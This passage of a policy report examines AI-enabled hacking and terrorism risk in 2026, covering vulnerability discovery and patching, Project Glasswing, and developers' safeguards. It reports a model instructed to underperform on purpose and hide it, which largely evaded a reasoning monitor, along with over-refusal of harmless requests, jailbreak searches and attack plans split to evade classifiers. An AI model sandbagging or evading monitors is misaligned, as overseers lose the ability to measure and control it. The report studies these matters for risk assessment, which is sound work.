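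| Surveillance | Most, once the state has the data | Hours to days | Often years, since the state is the customer |
| Influence operations | Nearly all, except persuasion | Weeks, and often never | Days to close accounts |
| Fraud | Most | Until the victim pays | Days to weeks |

Quick feedback lets an agent turn a small chance of success into a large one. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working, whether in hacking or biology. An agent that can test an exploit every minute has about a 95 per cent chance of success within five hours. A biologist who needs a week for each attempt has about an 8 per cent chance after eight weeks. Quick feedback also helps developers improve the models, because they can train them on millions of tasks that a computer marks automatically, which they cannot do with cell cultures.

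Hacking was among the first serious dangers, and fraud also arrived early, as these measures would suggest. In 2025 Anthropic found someone offering a bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers. Fraud gets less attention in debates about frontier models because a model does not need to be very capable to chat with a lonely person. Hacking differed because it offered quick feedback on work that used to need rare skills.

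Cryptography is as digital as hacking and, with computer-checked proofs, about as easy to verify, yet AI produced important results in it only in late 2026. This is probably because finding a new attack on a well-studied cryptographic scheme is much harder than finding a flaw in neglected software. A field can meet every condition for rapid progress and still look safe, then change within weeks once models become good enough.

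The last column is a better guide to how bad an attack could be than to when it will come. A company can often stop a break-in by changing passwords and installing an update, but a city has no comparably quick way to stop a new virus. This is a good reason to take biological risk seriously, even though the trials have found much less uplift in laboratory work than in tasks done on a computer.

### Predicting a major attack

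The comparison can also help with predictions. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, an October 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might lead to such an attack. It defines a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, thresholds taken from laws on frontier AI. The paper offers nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios. Stephen Casper, one of its authors, explains the reasoning in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*

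Casper expects the harm to come through biology, chemistry or hacking, the areas that AI companies and government institutes already watch. The definition's two thresholds, deaths and financial damage, seem to fit different fields. A cyberattack could cause a billion dollars in damage without anyone entering a laboratory, so the financial threshold looks technically easier to reach. But the event must also be terrorism, and the people known to have used agents for large intrusions were mostly spies and thieves. Terrorists may prefer killing people to causing financial damage, and those attacks would involve slow physical work.

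They may also use AI to plan more ordinary attacks, such as bombings. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. Juelich, who is also an author of the Belfer paper, cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress. Its investigators got viable plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This shows that the safeguards failed, but not how much the plans would add to what a terrorist could find or work out without AI. Still, a bombing planned with a chatbot could kill more than 50 people without any biology, chemistry or hacking.

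*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. That fits the cases in which models made existing work easier. It is less reassuring about biological attacks, where even a small increase in the chance of success could matter a great deal.

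Casper also thinks a very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Some of the evidence points that way. The reseller sent blocked biology questions to more permissive models, and the second researcher made do with Anthropic's weakest models. But the prediction is hard to prove wrong unless someone decides beforehand what counts as poor safeguards, because after an attack, almost any closed model that had helped would seem to have them. The Yemeni group got much of what it wanted from a model that refused many of its requests, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that model's safeguards were poor.

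## Whether the same gains help defenders more than attackers

Defenders can use the same model as a hacker to find and fix a flaw before the hacker exploits it. If an agent can find the second flaw in the dental practice's booking page, the company that maintains the software can run that agent too, and one fix will work for every customer. A lot then depends on how quickly hackers can exploit a flaw and how quickly defenders can fix it.

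### Discovery, repair, installation and attack

An organization is safe from a software flaw only after someone finds the flaw, the software company writes and tests a fix, and the organization installs it. An attacker has to find the flaw, or read about it, and write an exploit.

AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. Models can also draft fixes, but a maintainer still has to decide whether a report is right and whether the fix breaks something else. Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human capacity to check and report flaws and to design and deploy patches. The practice then has to install the patch, and the person who looks after its computers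 may come in only once a month.

Suppose the company releases a fix on 1 March and the practice installs it on 15 April, 45 days later. If attackers need 20 days after the release to write an exploit, the practice is exposed for 25 days. If a model cuts that to one day, the practice is exposed for 44. Writing the fix sooner would make all these dates earlier but wouldn't shorten the exposure, unless an attacker already knew about the flaw.

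Security companies disagree about how quickly attackers exploit published flaws. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German technology site. Recorded Future, another security company, told Carrier Management (2026) that the average had fallen from 72 hours to 24. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) reports that attackers tried 36 per cent of 332 exploited flaws within a day of publication. These companies watch different systems, and their figures leave out flaws that nobody exploited, but VulnCheck and Recorded Future both found that attackers were getting faster.

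### The case for defence

Developers can give a new model to defenders before anyone else. Similar models tend to find the same flaws, so a company that searches its software first will probably remove many of the flaws that an attacker with a comparable model would have found.

Defenders usually know more about the target too. The booking company has the source code its programmers wrote, along with its tests and design notes. An outsider often has only the finished program or the public website. Open-source software is an exception, since attackers can read that code as well.

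A repair also permanently removes the flaw it fixes. On the Linux news site LWN, a commenter called wtarreau suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than programmers wrote them, so projects could be clearing a long backlog. In *Significant raise of reports*, rgmoore (2026) found this plausible but replied that projects would also have to check new code just as carefully before accepting it. That is difficult because coding agents are producing so much of it. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Brockman says the company is training models to write "superhumanly secure code". Brockman also expects models to help prove mathematically that some software is secure.

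Brockman asked a public OpenAI model to check a personal website. The model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. That is close to the best case, because the site was simple and its owner could approve any change immediately. Large companies have made progress on harder systems. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

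### The case for attack

An attacker may still get in after a defender has removed nearly all of the flaws. Suppose the booking software has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of finding each one. If the company removes 95 of them, the attacker still has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one of the other five. If it removes 99, the chance drops to 20 per cent. Most of the reduction in risk comes from removing the last few flaws. Good defences therefore don't rely on flawless software. A careful practice, for example, keeps its patient records apart from its website.

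Many organisations don't install the fixes they already have, and better discovery of flaws doesn't solve that problem. Sultan's *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (2026) reports Verizon's findings on flaws that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had listed as under attack. Organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of those detected in their systems, and repairs were taking longer than before.

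A recent case resembles that of the dental practice. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, a free program for health records and practice management. In November 2026, VulnCheck and others published more than 100 vulnerabilities in it. VulnCheck had set up decoy copies in seven countries, none holding real patients' records. In *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, Baines (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of their official listing. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. Baines does not say that AI was involved, but a clinic that updates its software once a month would have been far too slow to fix the flaws before attackers began using them.

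Attackers can also skip the testing that slows defenders, since they don't much mind if an exploit crashes someone else's server. But attackers, too, have to deal with some AI-written junk. Peterson (2026) found in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that many supposed exploits published online contained no exploit code.

### What Project Glasswing has achieved

Project Glasswing is the largest public test of the argument that these gains help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Anthropic says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it wanted to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers got similar models. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in their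 own software by early June. The project later added about 150 organisations.

Outsiders mostly cannot see what the partners have fixed in their own products. They can follow only Anthropic's own search of open-source software, through a public ledger that had 7,349 entries on 2 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count of those entries by status.

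| Status | Entries | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 | The ledger records a repair |
| Disclosed | 4,866 | Maintainers have the report, but the ledger records no repair |
| Pre-disclosure | 193 | Anthropic has not yet sent the report |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | The entry repeats a flaw that is already known |
| Withdrawn | 419 | Anthropic has dropped the entry |

"Disclosed" means Anthropic has told the maintainers, not the public. Poireault is too generous in treating the first three groups, 5,276 entries in all, as validated flaws. Anthropic (2026) reports on its dashboard that it sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, and that these may contain false positives.

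VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that the project is failing. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 possible flaws to its total and marked only 15 more as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws as repaired, of which 217 also have the status "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the dashboard figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report.

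By Anthropic's measure, maintainers have fixed 12 per cent of the reported flaws, up from 6 per cent in May (97 of 1,596, as quoted from the same dashboard by Openwall, 2026). Repair has sped up but is still slow. Maintainers have released a little over three fixes a day since May, and at that rate the remaining 4,458 reports would take nearly four years. Many of them will prove to be duplicates or false alarms, but new reports also keep arriving. Users must also install a fix before it protects them.

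#### Too many reports for too few people

Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed only about a sixth of them (6,376) and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those. The confirmed flaws include some that someone else had already reported or that maintainers don't plan to fix. Anthropic says it has many confirmed flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

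Maintainers have been less impressed than the firms. The curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, rated six as minor and had nine left to assess. Curl has had unusually close scrutiny, so the same search may find more in other projects. But KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Experts hired by Anthropic had agreed with Claude's ratings far more often. Maintainers probably know better which parts of their software an attacker can reach.

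Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to a news story copied on longform.social. Curl now accepts reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, where more people can help with them. The site KIberblick runs a small AI search, checks every finding before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80 per cent of its 120 reports. This result suggests that checking findings first may do more good than finding more flaws, although the site is promoting its own project and 120 reports are easier to handle than 5,000.

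VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The number could equally be low because flaws were fixed before anyone used them, which was the goal, so it isn't enough on its own to tell which explanation is right.

### Twice as many recorded flaws

Glasswing accounts for about 0.5 per cent of the flaws published in 2026. By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A separate count the next morning found 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. The company says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent.

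At a steady share of 1.4 per cent, the number of exploited flaws still doubles as the total grows, from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026, close to the estimate for that year.

VulnCheck's other figures make the doubling less certain. In August its researcher Patrick Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year. According to Trend Micro (2026), nearly 50 per cent more flaws were published in the first half of the year than in the same period of 2025, so if Garrity was right, the share exploited must have fallen by about a third by then. Yet *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* (Miravi) reports that VulnCheck counted only 422 exploited flaws among those published in 2025. A rise from 422 to 1,363 would be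 more than a tripling. These counts most likely include different things.

Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published. It dates an exploited flaw by when a catalogue first listed it, so a flaw published years ago can count towards 2026. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the published total even if software is no worse. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that some issuers have also been clearing backlogs. If these changes explained most of the increase, the exploited share should have fallen. But the exploited count may also have grown because VulnCheck has added new sources that monitor for attacks.

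The count for 2026 may also be too low, because attackers haven't had time to use the newest flaws. About 40,000 of the year's entries date from September or later, and VulnCheck puts the median delay before exploitation at 80 days.

Defenders probably have more urgent fixes to install than they had in 2025, although "twice as many" is only a rough estimate. The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the number of victims, because a single flaw in a popular product can expose thousands of organisations, and attackers can use stolen passwords to break in without exploiting any flaw.

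### The cost of patching quickly

Installing every update at once is risky because updates can break things. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed one of them, the National Security Agency's, to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said its own did not stem from AI.

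Small risks add up when updates come often. Suppose each update has a 1 per cent chance of taking the practice's booking system down (an invented figure). The chance of at least one outage in a year is then about 11 per cent with 12 updates and about 63 per cent with 100. Testing every update first would lower the risk but leave the practice exposed for longer.

Organisations can reduce the problem by choosing what to patch first. In June, CISA told US federal agencies to ask four questions about each flaw: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

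This is sensible advice, but it depends on someone noticing the attacks. None of the OpenEMR flaws was on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities in early December, even though attackers had been using them for weeks.

### The defender's window

OpenAI argues that defenders have a temporary advantage. It first released its strongest hacking abilities only to defenders it trusted, and Brockman wrote in the summer of 2026 that open-weight models were only a few months behind. The "defender's window" is the time before attackers everywhere have comparable tools. Brockman thinks organisations that use this time to fix old flaws and automate their defences could end up safer than they have ever been.

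In *The defender's window is closing*, OpenAI warned that agents could already run long operations by abusing open-weight models. The company sells defensive tools, so it benefits if customers hurry to buy them, though OpenAI's Greg Brockman acknowledges that competitors' products would also work.

The bigger difficulty is that the window lasts months while repairs, judging by Glasswing, take years. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers, and Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. Both offers pay for model use, which may help with writing and testing patches, but neither pays for more maintainers.

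Anthropic also plans to shorten how long it waits before publishing serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, from 90 days in its earlier policy. That makes sense if attackers would soon find the same flaws anyway. But a volunteer project with dozens of unread reports might not fix a flaw before its details are published.

Governments have urged organisations to hurry too. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the agencies called for a response from entire organisations and society as a whole. Britain's NCSC again called for a response after the Zero Energy result. The attackers it had observed in November were still using familiar weaknesses, so prompt updates, a second proof of identity at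 login and good monitoring should stop many of them.

### Who gains and who remains exposed

Organisations gain most when they control every step from finding a flaw to installing the fix. Mozilla can search its own code with a model, repair hundreds of flaws in one release and send the new version to its users. Large technology companies can do the same with their internal systems, and they have often had early access to the best models.

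Open-source projects gain less than the number of vulnerabilities found suggests, because a free search gives a small team more work. If the team can't keep up, everyone who builds on its software has to wait longer for fixes.

Small operators are the most exposed. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, singles out those in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Like the dental practice, they may now be worth attacking, and they often have old equipment and nobody whose main job is security.

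Whether the dental practice becomes safer depends mostly on its supplier. If the booking company runs and updates the software on its own servers, the practice may become safer without doing anything. If the software runs on an old computer behind the reception desk, every flaw the company finds and announces puts the practice in more danger until someone installs the fix.

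## How developers limit misuse

AI companies can make it harder for a thief to use their models against a business such as a dental practice, although they can't install the business's software updates. Before releasing a model, a company tests how dangerous it is, decides which safeguards it needs, and chooses who may use which version.

### OpenAI's two capability levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, neither of which forbids a release. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it judges that safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical while in development, OpenAI must also protect the development work, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders decide.

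In cybersecurity, High broadly covers models that remove a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating an operation against a reasonably hardened target. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's 2025 version, calls this threshold vague and objects to its focus on automation, because models could greatly strengthen human attackers before automating anything. Several of the most serious compromises that Anthropic found in 2026 partly support this objection, since a person directed every step.

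A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new end-to-end strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A model that could steal from every poorly defended business in the country, but from none with good security, would meet neither condition.

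### Why GPT-6 Astra reached Critical

Before Astra, OpenAI had rated none of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, above High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. It paused any internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical, and two days later it released the model with new safeguards.

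The strongest evidence came from tests reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in which OpenAI's security experts watched the model but were not allowed to give it ideas. The model could direct up to 64 subordinate agents. In 29 hours, it broke out of a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and in another 12 it adapted the attack to the official release. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

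These results fit the "without human intervention" part of the first condition well. They are weaker evidence for the "many" systems part, because the system card describes successes against one browser and one operating system, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI had to judge how far the results would generalise. Choosing the higher level was sensible, because a mistaken High rating could leave dangerous development work unprotected, which is worse than wasting some time and money on a mistaken Critical rating.

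Any such judgement depends on the tests showing what the model can do. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, this isn't evidence that it deliberately underperformed in its real tests, but it makes a low score from a future model less reassuring.

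### Thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for automated research. None of the four is specifically about hacking. In February, the Frontier Model Forum listed a cyber threshold from an earlier version of the policy, the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks".

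Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so it doesn't wait for a model to cross one of the four thresholds before restricting it. But outsiders can less easily predict decisions that aren't based on those thresholds, or hold the company to them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a cyber threshold. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind also sets earlier alert thresholds so that it can prepare before a model reaches this level. Before releasing such a model, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it.

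When Google DeepMind decides whether the risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models offer. Under its framework, the added risk of releasing a model is probably low if a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind can therefore use a narrower measure of uplift to decide whether to release a model than it uses to decide whether the model is dangerous.

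Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A review of the current version of its safety framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the stronger security standard but criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

### Trained refusals

A company that decides its model is dangerous needs ways to stop users from misusing it. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey by the research organisation GovAI, groups these methods into those that change the model, such as filtering its training data or training it to refuse harmful requests, and those that control its use, such as monitoring and limiting access. Tests before release help companies choose among them.

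Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it many harmful and harmless requests and rewarding it for declining the harmful ones. They also train it to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make it give help that it should refuse.

OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks written by other AI models, with its classifiers and other outer safeguards switched off. The table shows how often each model refused to give unsafe help.

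| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe risk | 10.3% | 98.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are low partly because OpenAI tested it with jailbreaks designed to defeat the company's earlier models. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often the older model refused ordinary harmful requests. Astra also had an advantage because it had trained against some of the same kinds of attack. OpenAI reduced this advantage by taking half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used in training.

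#### Why 91.5 per cent does not stop a persistent attacker

The refusal rate describes single attempts, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has an 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 59 per cent after ten attempts and about 90 per cent after 26.

Real attempts to misuse a model aren't independent of each other. A model that recognises a harmful request may refuse it however often someone repeats it. But a method that works once may work again for other people, and a person can learn from each refusal. A fixed list of prompts doesn't adapt in this way, so OpenAI also tests with attacker models that adapt during a conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than its predecessors, but the test gets harder to pass as the number of attempts rises.

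A high refusal rate is still valuable because failed attempts give the company a chance to notice the attacker. If an attack needed ten separate pieces of forbidden help and attempts were independent, the attacker would need about 118 attempts on average with Astra, compared with 24 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra would refuse about 108 of those 118, and the company might close the account long before the last one.

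OpenAI makes a similar argument about biology, where it thinks an attacker would need tailored help with many steps. The argument is weaker for a coding agent, because one request that gets past the safeguards can start hours of work. The company therefore also needs safeguards that monitor the agent while it works.

### Classifiers and monitoring

OpenAI checks conversations in two stages. A fast classifier flags those that touch on hacking or dangerous biology. A slower model then compares each response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. For some uses, another classifier monitors patterns inside Astra as it writes. If these patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it.

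Screening conversations in two stages helps because attackers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 conversations in a million are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a second check of the flagged conversations had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the system would block about 90 malicious conversations and 100 harmless ones. Even an accurate system can therefore interrupt as many honest users as criminals.

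A classifier that checks each request separately can miss a plan spread over many requests, as Anthropic found when GTG-1002 split its attack into harmless-looking tasks. OpenAI includes work split across sessions, accounts and products in its threat model, and its monitors check more context for high-risk users.

Monitoring over time is difficult when customers don't want the AI company to keep their data. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a system for businesses that combines a promise to retain no data with automated monitoring for misuse, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026).

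#### How companies test these safeguards

OpenAI tested Astra's combined safeguards by having AI models search for jailbreaks. Running Astra for one part of this search took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on one A100 chip. The search found new ways to get help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies also tried to break the safeguards, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how much of its skill the model retains.

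Anthropic has also automated the search for weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. It aimed to find at least as many important weaknesses this way as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program, which rewards them for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing the automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.

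These searches are more demanding than a fixed test because the attackers can adapt. OpenAI's automated attackers could also see the model's reasoning and the company's internal policies, which ordinary users cannot. But a search that finds no weakness does not prove that none exists, and OpenAI expects some broadly effective jailbreaks to remain.

### Risky accounts and verified identities

Developers often can't tell a security tester from a thief by the wording of a request, so they also consider who is asking. When an account looks suspicious, OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter setting in which it refuses most dual-use security work. OpenAI can also monitor the account more closely, limit its access to the most capable models, prompt the user to apply for verified access, or ban the account. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label requests by user, which lets OpenAI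 act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

Bans don't reliably keep people out. The operator of the biology platform that Anthropic shut down returned within days. Identity checks should make returning harder. OpenAI requires them of individuals who want fuller access for security work, while organisations can apply on behalf of their teams.

Approval also makes an account worth stealing, so individuals must turn on stronger login protection before they can use Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's version of Astra for defenders. OpenAI still monitors approved users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

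### Three ways to release a dangerous model

Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing partners and a few others, so most criminals could not try to jailbreak it. Most defenders also lacked access, including the people who maintain small projects such as the booking software.

Anthropic then released its strongest models in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was broadly available but blocked dual-use security work, while Mythos 5 kept those abilities for vetted organisations. The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. This arrangement lets ordinary programmers use the model's coding skill, but the safety of the public version depends on its safeguards.

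In August Anthropic began letting business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code without giving them direct access to the model. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot ask the model to write an exploit. The booking company could use such a scan to protect its customers.

OpenAI released Astra to the public with strict safeguards, then gave a small group of testers fuller access for advanced security work. It planned to expand that access through Daybreak Blue. The system card compares how often Astra completes security tasks at each level of access.

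| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a sample exploit to show that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Testing a system's defences by attacking it | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and fixing flaws. In a separate test, it fully completed only 3.5 per cent of arbitrary hacking requests. Approved defenders can therefore do most of their usual work without getting an unrestricted model.

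### What safeguards cost defenders

A sample exploit shows a maintainer that a report is worth reading, but standard Astra, the public version, almost never writes one. Someone who uses it to find a flaw in the booking software may have to report the flaw without proof. Maintainers already receive more unconfirmed reports than they can check, so this restriction, which is meant to slow attackers, may also delay repairs.

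OpenAI acknowledged before the release that Astra's safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". The safeguards may pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Some of these interruptions come from a system that monitors the model itself for unauthorised actions, so not all of them result from efforts to prevent misuse.

An outside test in biology gives a rough measure of the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. SecureBio, a non-profit, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99 to 95.3 per cent. Astra therefore let through about half as many harmful requests as GPT-5.6 Sol, but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones.

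Refusing some legitimate requests to prevent misuse is easier to justify in biology than in hacking. A biologist who loses an afternoon to a refusal can ask someone else, while one answer to a terrorist could do far more damage. In hacking, refusing defenders also carries a security risk, because every flaw they fail to confirm may stay open to attackers.

More targeted access can reduce these drawbacks, but people still have to repair the software. In October, Anthropic (2026) offered the operators of power, water and transport systems on-site engineers as well as models. It also acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

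### What remains voluntary

The law covers some of this work. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices meet new requirements in California and the European Union, but says the *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond those requirements. Anthropic still described its policy as voluntary in December. Each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether its models have reached them, and can change its policy later.

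Developers often change their policies. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes added checks. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. Others relaxed requirements. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but a company that can extend its own deadlines is not bound by them as it would be by a law.

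Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it will not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations by itself. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That is a serious argument, but the new policy makes the commitment weakest under intense competition, when a company will be most tempted to neglect safety.

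Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* while it was still assessing Astra. OpenAI did not loosen the conditions for Critical for Astra, since they were the same in the August warning and the September system card. But no outside body had to approve OpenAI's judgement or the release.

Voluntary policies can still delay a release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed its next frontier model to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could wait longer if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. The delay suggests the company takes its safety work seriously, but Anthropic alone will decide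 when that work is good enough.

A model can also do harm before its release. The Hugging Face breach, for example, involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed certain larger runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements for them.

Someone could also steal an unreleased model or misuse it from inside the company, and developers' policies differ on how to prevent this. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at its Critical level. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for models it releases, but it also protects stored models from theft. It considers its background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff.

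A competitor's decision could weaken any of these policies. If another company released a model as capable as Mythos with few safeguards, that would be a reason under Google DeepMind's framework to accept more risk from its own release, and Anthropic's framework would not commit Anthropic to holding back alone.

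## How dangerous capability spreads

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. By about the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model that wrote exploits almost as well. It came from Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the scores. GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's V8 component in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 per cent of the tasks and Mythos Preview at 6 per cent. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, had scored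 zero. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the danger, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

### Why a download is permanent

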